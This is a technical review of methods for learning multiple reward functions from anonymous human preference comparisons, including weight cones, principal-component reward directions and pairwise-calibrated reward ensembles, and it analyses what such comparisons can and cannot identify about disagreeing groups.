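ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, lists the work as a workshop paper at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference. All of the results above come from the team that developed the method. Later papers have cited it more than they have tested it. Shirali and colleagues mention it in one sentence of an appendix, as a way to produce a Pareto front of models, and their experiments compare other methods. Kalra and colleagues note that it has no built-in way to adapt to users.

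Shirali and colleagues' experiments suggest a more demanding test. They took real prompts and replies from HH-RLHF and replaced the human judgements with those of three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the new labels. Because they had chosen each type's reward function, they could measure success exactly. A single reward function fitted to anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases. When it was fitted to labels on which all three types agreed, the figure was 93.9%.

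The same data could show whether Pareto Optimal Preference Learning finds a reward function for each type, including the one that wants medium length. Making one type rare would test the case where a set of reward functions is most needed. The two groups were equal in size in both the artificial test and the chatbot test, so neither test shows whether a minority's reward function would survive 100 generations of selection.

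## Recovering a range of trade-offs between known objectives

Pareto Optimal Preference Learning has to discover what people disagree about. The problem is easier if developers already know the objectives and are unsure only how people balance them. A smart thermostat, for example, should save energy and keep people comfortable, but households weigh the two differently. Cherukuri and Lala propose preference-based multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning for this case. It aims to recover a range of weightings and a good policy for each. "Pareto-optimal" here refers to a policy's returns on the objectives. The method can estimate one person's weighting, but it can't separate several weightings in an anonymous pool of preferences.

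### The cone of weights

Let V(π) be the vector of policy π's expected discounted returns on d objectives. A person with weights w values the policy at w·V(π), the weighted sum of these returns. The person chooses between two policies according to the Bradley-Terry model, with these values as the rewards and η as the confidence parameter.

Suppose a household puts weight 0.3 on energy saving and 0.7 on comfort. It values a policy with returns of (10, 2) at 4.4 and one with returns of (6, 6) at 6, so with η = 1 it picks the second policy 83% of the time.

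Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Cherukuri and Lala therefore work with a cone, which contains every admissible weighting and all its positive multiples. With two objectives, the cone is a wedge between two rays from the origin. If households put between 30% and 60% of their weight on energy, the rays pass through (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4).

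The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each comparison, subtract one policy's returns from the other's.
2. Fit weights to these differences by logistic regression, which here is just a Bradley-Terry fit. Combine several such fits into an estimated cone.
3. Draw K weightings at random from the cone.
4. For each weighting, find the policy with the highest weighted return by value iteration, a standard method for working out the best action in every state.
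5. Keep the policy's returns unless those of a policy already in the set dominate them.

Step 5 should rarely remove anything, because no policy can dominate one that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights.

### Assumptions and the number of comparisons

The method assumes that people weigh objectives linearly. This excludes someone who always puts safety first and considers speed only to break ties. Weighted sums can also miss compromises. If the only possible returns are (10, 2), (2, 10) and (5, 5), no weighting makes (5, 5) the best, even though neither alternative dominates it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that allowing randomized policies removes this gap in problems with finitely many states and actions. In this example, choosing between the first two options with a fair coin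 toss gives expected returns of (6, 6), which dominate (5, 5).

Value iteration requires the developer to know how actions change the state. The compared policies must also differ in enough ways to reveal every weight. If each comparison trades one unit of energy saving for one unit of comfort, the choices reveal only the difference between the two weights.

Under these assumptions, Cherukuri and Lala state that the number of comparisons needed is of order

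d × log(1/δ) / ε²

where ε is the allowed error in the direction of the weights and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. They also give a lower bound of order d/ε².

The proof of the upper bound supports only a weaker rate than the one stated. It shows that N comparisons bring the fit's average penalty within about √(d log(1/δ)/N) of the best possible, and that the error in the weights is about the square root of that gap. The number of comparisons needed for error ε therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of the stated 1/ε², which is a hundred times as many at ε = 0.1. The stated rate is probably right, since a standard argument based on the slope of the penalty at the true weights would give 1/ε².

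Computing the policies may be a bigger obstacle, because the number of weightings to draw grows as (1/ε)^(d−1). Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 requires 10 weightings for two objectives, 10,000 for five and 10¹⁹ for twenty. Even ten objectives look impractical unless the cone is very narrow, though Cherukuri and Lala suggest the method for up to about twenty.

### What the comparisons recover

Cherukuri and Lala describe the reward vector as hidden, but the regression needs every policy's returns on every objective, and their detailed algorithm takes the reward vector as an input. The developer must therefore know the objectives and be able to measure them. Comparisons under a single weighting depend only on each policy's weighted total, so they couldn't reveal the objectives.

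The proof also recovers only one weight vector at a time. To build a cone, it combines fits to subsets of the data "designed to cover the extreme directions". Designing such subsets requires knowing which comparisons share a weighting, and anonymous comparisons lack that information. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, makes this requirement explicit by starting from separate datasets, each from an expert with one fixed weighting.

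The guarantee for the cone is also one-sided. It ensures that every estimated weighting is close to an admissible one, which would hold even if the cone contained only one household's weighting. Serving everyone requires the converse, that every admissible weighting is close to an estimated one.

Suppose we pool preferences from households with opposite priorities. Half weight energy at 0.8 and comfort at 0.2, and the other half do the reverse. Both groups judge the same pairs of policies, and every pair has a counterpart with energy and comfort swapped. Swapping the objectives therefore leaves the pooled data unchanged. Since the logistic fit has only one best solution, it must weight the objectives equally, which matches neither group.

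| Returns (energy, comfort) | Value to energy savers | Value to comfort lovers | Value under the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 8.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| (7, 7) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (2, 10) | 3.6 | 8.4 | 6 |

The pooled weighting matches neither group's and selects (7, 7) for everyone. That is a reasonable compromise, but each group would prefer a different policy, which it values at 8.4. Refitting to random subsets of the pool doesn't help, because each subset contains roughly the same mixture of the two groups. As data accumulate, the estimated cone shrinks around equal weights and excludes both groups' actual weightings.

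A developer who knows the objectives can offer a range of trade-offs more simply, without any comparisons, by computing the best policy for each of an evenly spaced set of weightings and letting each household choose. Comparisons become useful when there are too many objectives to cover every weighting, but finding each person's weights takes several answers from that person.

### The thermostat and grid tests

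Cherukuri and Lala tested the method on a simulated thermostat with three temperatures and three actions: heat, cool or do nothing. They generated 60 random policies and simulated noisy choices between them, using true weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and η = 5. Over 20 runs, the estimated weights averaged 0.232 and 0.768.

They then compared the method with three simpler ones over ten runs. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute errors in the two weights, and the spread measures how far apart the resulting policies' returns are.

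| Method | Error in weights | Spread of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Random weightings | 0.3544 | 4.50 |
| Fixed set of random weightings | 0.4297 | 4.30 |
| One fitted weighting | 0.1393 | 0 |
| Estimated cone | 0.1363 | 0.33 |

The cone is only 0.003 more accurate than a single fitted weighting. In a separate test over 15 runs, the full method's average error was 0.259, with a standard deviation of 0.117, so a gap of 0.003 could easily be chance.

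Cherukuri and Lala count the cone's greater spread as an advantage, but every simulated choice used the same true weighting, so there was no disagreement to recover. They built the cone by bootstrapping (refitting the weights to random resamples of the same comparisons), so its width reflects estimation error. With enough data, the cone would narrow to a single line.

They also interpret a plot of six inferred weightings as evidence of realistic human behaviour, because the comfort weight stays above 0.9 until the energy weight reaches about 0.35 and then drops quickly. But the user was simulated and had no such habit. The curve is probably just part of a circle, because the algorithm draws weight vectors of length 1. At that length, an energy weight of 0.35 requires a comfort weight of 0.94, and an energy weight of 0.6 requires a comfort weight of 0.8.

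With a third objective, air quality, the average error was 0.199. In a grid world with three objectives, it was 0.129, and the method found about 19 non-dominated policies per run. The method can estimate three weights reasonably well when given the objectives, but showing whether it can recover conflicting weightings from a pool would need a different test.

### Finding the objectives in the comparisons

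Other recent methods try to learn the objectives themselves from comparisons that don't record which quality the person was judging. The strongest results come from Decomposed Reward Models, which Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. An existing model first describes each answer as a list of numbers. Like Kalra and colleagues' method, Decomposed Reward Models then finds the directions in which the differences between preferred and rejected answers vary most (the principal components) and weights them using a few of a new user's comparisons. Each direction serves as a reward function.

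Luo and colleagues extracted directions from 550,000 comparisons and tested the first 100 on five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour. The multi-direction methods got five labelled examples of each quality. The table shows how often each method, using features from two existing reward models, chose the right answer.

| Method | Gemma-2B features | Llama-3-8B features |
|---|---|---|
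| One reward function | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Random directions, best version | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

Random directions are the fairest baseline, because the single reward function got no examples to adapt to. The principal components beat them by about five to six percentage points. For humour with Gemma features, accuracy rose from 69.0% with one reward function to 97.5%. The source of the features also matters. When Luo and colleagues took them from an ordinary chat model instead of a reward model, overall accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 74.6% for one reward function.

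These directions describe how answers differ and contain almost no information about what people prefer. Principal components depend on products of the entries in each difference. A difference of (3, 1) gives the products 9, 3 and 1. If the other answer had won, the difference would be (−3, −1), which gives the same products. Which answer won affects the directions only through the average difference, which the method subtracts first. A pool dominated by one group and a pool dominated by its opponents could therefore yield nearly the same directions. The same is true of the shared directions in Kalra and colleagues' method.

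Luo and colleagues also derive a connection between principal components and Bradley-Terry fits, but they leave the sign of a constant open. The constant is −¼. Because it is negative, a fit of fixed length favours the direction of least variance when leads are small and the average difference is zero. The case for the method therefore rests on its test results.

Other work makes the directions easier to understand. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each difference from a few of 32 learned features. A language model then described the features in words, such as "uses emojis". The features averaged 0.672 at predicting choices, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4%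 of annotators' written explanations, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which studies language models acting as judges, reports that a sparse autoencoder found over four times as many features with reliable descriptions as principal component analysis did.

Movva and colleagues needed annotator identities to find out which features divide people. They estimated that 18% of annotators in one dataset preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, unlike the majority. Without identities, they could have measured only the average effect of using paragraphs.

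Developers can also ask a language model to propose the objectives. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a model give reasons for choosing each option, then condense those reasons into 10 to 15 named dimensions. The dimensions captured about 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers. In experiments on dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, they still predicted people's further choices better than random dimensions did.

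### Letting the choices shape the rewards

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use the recorded choices to learn the reward functions themselves. Their model fits K reward functions at once:

P(a over b) = [the sum of weight k × σ(lead k) over all K functions]

Lead k is a's lead under function k, and the weights depend on the prompt. Training adjusts both the functions and the weights to make the recorded choices more probable. A second stage uses further comparisons with added context, such as a user's instructions, to learn which functions to favour. Shen and colleagues report that the full method performs as well as fully supervised ones.

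Developers still have to choose K. The functions may not correspond to groups of people, because the weights depend on the prompt and a function could specialise in a topic instead. For two of the training sets, Shen and colleagues removed pairs in which the same response scored higher on every rated quality, so conflicts between qualities were more common than in ordinary data.

Drago and colleagues change the question instead. A person can prefer either option, call them equal or say that they can't be compared. For two objectives, let x and y be the first option's leads on each. Each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score:

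| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (x + y)/2 |
| Second is better | −(x + y)/2 |
| Equal | α |
| Can't compare | γ × \|x − y\|/√2 + β |

The constants α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict. With α = 0.1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the person has a 96% chance of answering "first is better" when the leads are 4 and 4, and an 85% chance of answering "can't compare" when they are 4 and −4.

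Drago and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied comparisons of this kind can identify two objectives, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. If the learned objectives don't conflict more strongly than the true ones, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives produce the same answers, because the model depends only on the sum and the spread of the leads.

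This approach could help when one person feels torn between objectives, but it doesn't solve the problem of hidden groups. An energy saver and a comfort lover may each have a clear preference and never answer "can't compare", even though they disagree with each other.

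## Sets of rewards that match how many people disagree

When people with clear preferences disagree about two answers, the vote share shows how many are on each side. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses vote shares to build an ensemble, a set of weighted reward functions. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer one answer equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer *a* to *b*, functions with 70% of the weight should score *a* above *b*.

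Halpern and colleagues accept any ensemble that reproduces the vote shares, since many different mixtures of views produce the same shares. Unlike Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, their method doesn't try to find hidden groups. They argue that preferences shift with context, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

### Definition and example

The ensemble's prediction of the vote share p(a, b) is

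q(a, b) = the total weight of the functions that score a above b

where the weights add up to 1. The calibration error is the average of (q(a, b) − p(a, b))² over prompts and over pairs of answers sampled from the original policy. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if this error is at most ε. Squaring makes the numbers look small: an error of 0.01 means that predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points.

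In *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, a talk on this work, Micha uses an example in which two-thirds of people rank three answers A, B, C and one-third rank them B, A, C. The table compares three ensembles.

| | A over B | A over C | B over C | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 100% | 100% | |
| Only A, B, C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.037 |
| Both rankings, equal weights | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.009 |
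| Both rankings, weights ⅔ and ⅓ | 67% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Only the order of the scores counts, so a function that puts A ahead by 0.01 has the same effect as one that puts it ahead by 10. This suits policies trained with a small penalty τ, which nearly always give the higher-scoring of two answers. With a larger penalty, the policies' answers match the vote shares less closely. Suppose functions with 80% of the weight prefer A, and every policy gives its preferred answer 90% of the time. Together, the policies give A only 74% of the time. Halpern and colleagues accept this simplification because a definition based on the policies would also depend on the policy that training started from.

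### Hard to find exactly, easier to approximate

An ensemble with one reward function per person would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody can observe those functions, and there would be far too many. For a single prompt with m possible answers, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 weighted rankings are always enough to match the vote shares, or 46 for ten answers. Each ranking can be written as a list of 0s and 1s, with one entry per pair of answers, and the vote shares are a weighted average of these lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points, and here d is the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2.

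Halpern and colleagues prove that finding those rankings is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares. This is hard because some tables of vote shares can't come from any population. For example, a ranking can satisfy at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so their vote shares can't add up to more than 200%. All three shares can therefore be 65%, but not 70%. The constraints become far more complicated with many answers. A fast way to find calibrated ensembles would also be a fast way to tell which tables are possible. That would give a fast solution to the well-known NP-hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible run backwards.

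Approximate calibration needs few functions. For any ε, some ensemble of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, has an error of at most ε. To prove this, suppose we pick k people at random and give their reward functions equal weight. On any pair, the ensemble's expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true vote share, and this is never more than 1/(4k). The same limit holds for the average over all pairs, so at least one choice of k people has an average squared error of at most 1/(4k).

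The number of reward functions needed doesn't depend on how many people, prompts or answers there are. Eight functions can always achieve an error of 0.031, which is a typical miss of 18 percentage points. Guaranteeing a typical miss of 10 points takes 25 functions, and 5 points takes 100. The proof shows only that such ensembles exist, because it relies on reward functions that nobody can observe.

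An ensemble can have low error and still ignore a small group. If it leaves out a group that makes up a share s of the population and rescales the other weights, its error rises from zero to at most s². Ignoring 5% of people therefore produces an error of at most 0.0025. A random poll of eight people has a 66% chance of including nobody from a group that size.

### Removing extreme members

A calibrated ensemble might contain a function that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a disagreement score, the chance that a function and a randomly chosen person disagree about a random pair. They call a function an outlier if its score is above

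β × (the lowest possible score) + (β + 1) × √ε

where β is a number of at least 2 that the developer chooses. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight. Removing the most extreme members gets rid of every outlier and leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². The developer needs no new votes for this, because it is enough to compare each function with the ensemble's own weighted vote.

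The guarantee is useful when people mostly agree. Suppose ε is 0.0001, the lowest possible disagreement score is 2% and β is 11. Outliers are then the functions that disagree with people more than 34% of the time. They make up at most a tenth of the weight, and the error after removing them is at most 0.012.

The guarantee becomes uninformative when people disagree more. In the MultiPref data, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority, so even the best single reward function disagrees with people about 37% of the time. The outlier threshold then exceeds 100% unless β is below 2.7, and for those values of β the bound on the error is at least 0.35. This is weaker than the bound of 0.25 that comes from predicting a 50% vote share for every pair.

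The disagreement score also measures how far a reward function is from the mainstream, not how harmful it is. If 95% of people agree about everything and the other 5% hold the opposite views, the minority's reward function disagrees with a random person 95% of the time, so pruning could easily remove it. Developers would want that if the minority likes dangerous answers, but not if it simply has different needs.

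### Learning from a limited number of votes

In practice, only a few people vote on each pair, so observed vote shares vary by chance. With four votes on an evenly split pair, chance adds 0.0625 to the expected squared error. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which studies how annotators rate the severity of cyberbullying, similarly notes that even a model that predicted the whole pool's split exactly couldn't match five sampled labels.

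The expected contribution of this noise is the same for every ensemble, even with a single vote per pair, so it doesn't change which ensemble is best. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, given enough pairs, the error measured on the data is close to the true error plus this constant for all ensembles of k functions at once. The required number of pairs grows with k and with the flexibility of the reward functions.

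The bound only becomes informative with a very large number of pairs. For eight functions with 4,096 adjustable weights each, the guaranteed margin doesn't fall below 1, the largest possible error, until about 39 million pairs, and it reaches 0.1 at about 12 billion. The theorem therefore shows that calibration is learnable in principle, but evidence that thousands of pairs are enough has to come from experiments.

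Developers with a fixed budget must also choose between many votes on a few pairs and few votes on many pairs. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to state the vote share of a pair directly. They used 50,000 votes, either as ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts or as one vote on each of 50,000. With Google's Gemma-2-9B model, the squared error was 0.097 with ten votes per prompt and 0.076 for the best version with one vote per prompt. This suggests that single votes on more pairs work better, although the training methods also differed, and the votes came from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing random personas.

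### Fitting each function to the remaining error

Searching for all the functions and weights at once would take too much computation. Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time instead:

1. Fit a first reward function so that σ(r(a) − r(b)), its Bradley-Terry probability for a, is as close as possible to the observed vote share.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed share.
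3. Fit a new reward function to these remainders.
4. Add it to the ensemble, and choose all the weights again to minimise the error on the training data.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the error on separate validation data stops falling.

A remainder can be negative, but σ lies between 0 and 1, so step 3 makes sense only if the data list pairs in both orders, or in random order. The two orders together then pull the new function's probability towards ½ plus the remainder. Where the ensemble already matches the vote share, the remainder is zero, and they pull the new function towards a tie.

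Applying these steps to Micha's example, with exact vote shares and unrestricted rewards, gives the following.

| Round | New function's ranking | Weights after refitting | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1 | 0.037 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 5/6, 1/6 | 0.019 |
| 3 | B, A, C | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0 |

In round 2, only the comparison between A and B has a remainder, so the new function puts B well above A and leaves C in the middle. This ranks C above A, which nobody does. Round 3 produces the minority's actual ranking, and refitting reduces the weight of the round 2 function to zero. With real data and a limited number of rounds, this correction isn't guaranteed, and some functions may keep their weight even though they contradict preferences that everyone shares.

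### The experiments

Halpern and colleagues fitted ensembles of up to eight functions on four datasets. The functions started from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, and each took one pass through the data. (Their main text describes freezing all but the new final layer, whereas the appendix describes training the whole model.)

| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Voters | Average majority share |
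|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | People | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | People | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | Reward models | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | People | 84% |

They compared the ensembles with an ideal deterministic reward function, which always picks the majority's answer. If a share m of voters side with the majority on a pair, this function's error on that pair is (1 − m)². No single ordering can do better, so the average of these errors is a lower bound for any single function that gives only a yes or no on each pair. On held-out prompts from all four datasets, ensembles of two to four functions had an average error below this bound. The gains levelled off at around six functions.

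The floor has the advantage of using the majorities in the test data, which a trained model has to predict, but it is still easy to beat on some of the datasets. Predicting 50% for every pair gives an error of (m − ½)², which is lower than the floor on average whenever the average majority share is below 75%. If the held-out prompts resemble the full datasets, this prediction beats the floor by about 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2. An ensemble can produce it with just two members, by giving equal weights to any reward function and its exact reverse.

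The results for PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are more informative because the blind guess does worse than the floor on both, by about 0.01 and 0.09 respectively. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models rather than people, so the best evidence about human disagreement comes from Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset.

### A single model that predicts vote shares

The floor isn't the strongest baseline either, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also outputs probabilities. If each prompt comes with one pair of answers, a single reward function can match any vote share short of unanimity. An ensemble is better calibrated only when no single reward function can reproduce the vote shares among several answers. In the earlier example of cyclic majorities, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and has an error of 0.028, while three reward functions, one for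 each group, have no error.

Halpern and colleagues don't test this alternative, and evidence from other work is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry model for MultiPref became less confident when they trained it on every vote instead of the majority label. On pairs where annotators agreed, its average probability for the answer it favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the model trained on every vote was about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed, so its probabilities predicted vote shares poorly.

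Simple corrections can improve a single model considerably. Li and colleagues divided the raw scores of an untrained Gemma-2-9B judge by one fitted number, which lowered its squared error from 0.116 to 0.084. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, the same kind of correction lowered the error of a model trained on majority labels from 0.294 to 0.182, and a more flexible correction lowered it to 0.164. Neither correction used the annotators' label distributions, while models trained on those distributions reached about 0.155. Most of the gain came from making an overconfident model less confident. A deterministic ordering is maximally overconfident because it predicts 100% for every answer it prefers, so some of the ensembles' advantage over the floor probably also comes from being less confident.

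Other evidence favours ensembles. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compared them with single models trained on label shares, in classification tasks where annotators disagree. The ensembles matched the annotators' distribution more closely on every dataset, with up to 78% lower cross-entropy, another measure of prediction error. No experiment has yet given both kinds of model the same votes on pairs of chatbot answers.

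Even a perfectly calibrated single model would rank all answers on one scale and lead to one policy. An ensemble leads to several, so its value depends on whether its members represent different views, which the calibration error doesn't measure. Halpern and colleagues checked this by generating 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and correlating the members' rankings. The members ranked answers differently, with the highest correlations on Reddit TL;DR. In hand-picked examples, the top-ranked answers differed mostly in tone and emphasis. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, all five functions shown ranked cautious, neutral replies highest.

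Low correlation alone doesn't show that the reward functions capture real points of view, because functions fitted to noise would also disagree with one another. Later functions learn from what earlier ones leave unexplained, which includes chance variation in a handful of votes. Comparing the functions with the full rankings of actual people would be a better test.

### Calibration and the Pareto set

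Calibration and Pareto optimality are closely connected. If everyone prefers a to b, the reward functions that prefer a must hold 100% of the weight in a perfectly calibrated ensemble. Every function with nonzero weight therefore respects every unanimous preference.

Suppose the data also contain comparisons in both directions for every contested pair. Each member of the ensemble passes every comparison on the unanimous pairs, and reversing how it ranks a contested pair can't produce a function that dominates it, as noted earlier. So every member is in the Pareto set.

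The reverse isn't true, because calibration can rule out rankings that Pareto optimality allows. In the earlier example, where half the people rank three options A, B, C and half rank them C, A, B, four rankings are Pareto-optimal, but the only perfectly calibrated ensemble gives the two real rankings a weight of ½ each.

Calibration is also less sensitive to rare mistakes. One misclick among a million votes can enlarge the Pareto set, but it changes the vote share by only a millionth, so a calibrated ensemble gives the mistaken preference almost no weight. Frequent mistakes are a bigger problem. If everyone prefers a but 5% of votes are wrong, reward functions with 5% of the weight have to prefer b, as if 5% of people did.

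How much this matters depends on why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and could assign each pair more than one cause of disagreement. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of cases, respectively, which supports treating the votes as real differences in taste. But errors in the answers were a factor in 14% and 24%, and some raters may have missed them.

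Calibration adds weights to the Pareto set. It requires vote shares, which developers must either collect by asking several people about each pair or estimate from single votes on similar pairs. Matching the vote shares doesn't guarantee the right weight for each group. In the earlier 70–30 example, lexicase selection picks the smaller group's ranking less than 5% of the time, yet the resulting shares are within three percentage points of the true vote share on every pair.

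An approximately calibrated ensemble can also include members outside the Pareto set. A member with an eighth of the weight could contradict unanimous preferences on a tenth of all pairs while adding less than 0.002 to the error. Developers who care about unanimity should check directly whether each member respects it.

### Three ways to use an ensemble

Once developers have trained a policy on each reward function, Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the policies:

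- **Show several answers.** The system collects an answer from every policy and either presents them side by side or combines them into one. This suits brainstorming and open-ended advice.
- **Let the user choose.** The system uses the policy that best fits the preferences a user has stated, as a personal assistant might.
- **Sample by weight.** The system picks a policy at random, in proportion to its weight. Over many requests this keeps answers varied, which is useful in story-writing or recommendations.

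The college chatbot shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose one policy, with a weight of 20%, mentions the Pell Grant and the other doesn't. As before, the information is worth 10 units to low-income students, who are 20% of users, and −1 to everyone else.

| Method | Who sees the grant information | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Show both answers | Everyone | +1.2 |
| Let the user choose | Low-income students | +2.0 |
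| Sample by weight | A random fifth of users | +0.24 |

Sampling reproduces the vote share, but four out of five low-income students still don't see the information. A single Bradley-Terry reward would also reproduce the share at τ = 1, but only the ensemble does so when developers train with a much smaller τ. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers try to match a model's outputs to a distribution of human values.

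Letting the user choose among the learned reward functions gives the best result here, but the functions come without labels, so somebody has to work out what each one favours or ask the user for a few comparisons. Kalra and colleagues' method builds a new reward function for each user and works with however many comparisons the user is willing to make.

Halpern and colleagues deliberately keep the ensemble small. Fewer functions need less compute and storage, and in theory they generalise better from the same data. They also keep it small because a policy tailored to every individual could reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. But with only eight functions, small minorities are the most likely to have none of their own. For highly contested or sensitive topics, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that mirrors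 the population.

Calibration on pairs also does not determine how many people would rank an answer first among several, because populations with the same vote shares on every pair can have different favourites. This matters for a chatbot, which chooses from a vast number of possible replies. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends calibration to rankings of more than two answers. Halpern and colleagues say that to learn such rankings for a population, developers would have to ask people to rank several answers or pick the best of a larger set.

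## What anonymous comparisons can and cannot reveal

However many anonymous comparisons we collect, they can't distinguish populations that have the same vote shares on every pair. Suppose each comparison of a and b comes from a different, randomly chosen person. It favours a with probability p(a, b), the share of the population that prefers a to b, and the probability of the whole dataset is a product of such shares. Two populations with the same shares therefore produce any given dataset with the same probability.

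Many different populations can produce the same vote shares because there are far more rankings than pairs. Three options give only three vote shares, but it takes five numbers to specify how common each of the six rankings is. With five options, there are 10 vote shares and 119 such numbers. Part of the ambiguity arises because two people with exactly opposite rankings cancel out on every pair. If every ranking is as common as its reverse, every pair splits evenly, whichever rankings people hold.

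A method can therefore find the right groups from anonymous comparisons only if it makes an assumption that rules out the other populations. The assumption may be about how people make mistakes, which questions they answered, or what form their reward functions take.

### Three explanations of an even split

Saravanan and colleagues study one pair at a time and work out which populations could have produced its vote share. The right response to an even split depends on which of their three explanations is true. If everyone answers at random, a developer would want to average out the noise. If there are two firm camps, the developer would want to serve each side separately. If nobody has a preference and everyone has to choose, it might be better to ask a clearer question.

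In their model, a person asked about a pair prefers a, prefers b or has no preference, with probabilities that depend on the person. Call the chance of preferring a minus the chance of preferring b the person's lean. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ is the average lean.
- D, the lasting disagreement, is the variance of the lean across people.
- N is the average chance of having no preference.

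People with no preference toss a fair coin if they have to choose, so the vote share of a is (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous comparisons determine μ but leave open every combination of D and N that satisfies

N ≤ 1 − |μ| and D ≤ 1 − N − μ²

For an even split, μ is 0 and the possible values of (N, D) form a triangle. The three explanations are at its corners, with random answers at (0, 0), firm camps at (0, 1) and no preference at (1, 0), and mixtures of them fill the rest. The region shrinks as the vote becomes more lopsided, but at a vote share of 70%, N can still be anything up to 0.6.

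No statistical test based on anonymous comparisons can distinguish these explanations, because it gives each result with the same probability whichever explanation is true. A test that correctly detects firm camps 80% of the time also reports firm camps 80% of the time when people are answering at random. For any two explanations, the larger of the test's two error rates is at least 50%, which a coin toss would achieve.

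Assuming that people without a preference choose by flipping a fair coin is optimistic. Suppose 40% of people prefer a and the rest have no preference. With fair coins, a gets 70% of the votes. If people without a preference always pick the answer on the left, a gets 100% of the votes when it appears on the left and 40% when it appears on the right.

### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Asking each person about the same pair twice reveals D. Each choice of a scores +1 and each choice of b scores −1. If a person's two answers are independent, their product averages to the square of that person's lean. Averaging this over people and subtracting μ² gives D, the variance of the lean, which is therefore the covariance between the two answers. Equivalently, the rate at which two different people disagree exceeds the rate at which one person gives two different answers by D/2.

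The table shows four populations in which a gets about 70% of the votes, so that two different people disagree 42% of the time.

| Population | D | N | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| 70% always pick a, 30% always pick b | 0.84 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% always pick a, 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Half pick a 95% of the time, half 45% | 0.25 | 0 | 29.5% |

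Repeated questions separate the first two populations from each other and from the rest, but barely distinguish the third from the fourth. Letting people abstain distinguishes those two, because 60% of people would abstain in the third population and nobody would in the fourth. Abstention alone can't separate the first, second and fourth populations, so a developer needs both kinds of data to determine D and N.

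The assumption that repeated answers are independent is the weak point, because someone who picks at random the first time may remember the choice and repeat it, which would look like a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues note that lasting disagreement needn't reflect different values, since two people may consistently read the instructions differently.

They tested the theory only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. The task was to classify each pair as noise, lasting disagreement or no preference. With anonymous comparisons alone, accuracy stayed near chance. Adding either repeats or abstentions separated one case from the other two, and adding both separated all three. The simulation used 512 anonymous comparisons per pair and up to 64 responses of each other kind. Real datasets rarely have that many votes on one pair. Estimating the average D across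 a dataset takes only three answers per pair, provided two come from the same person and there are thousands of pairs.

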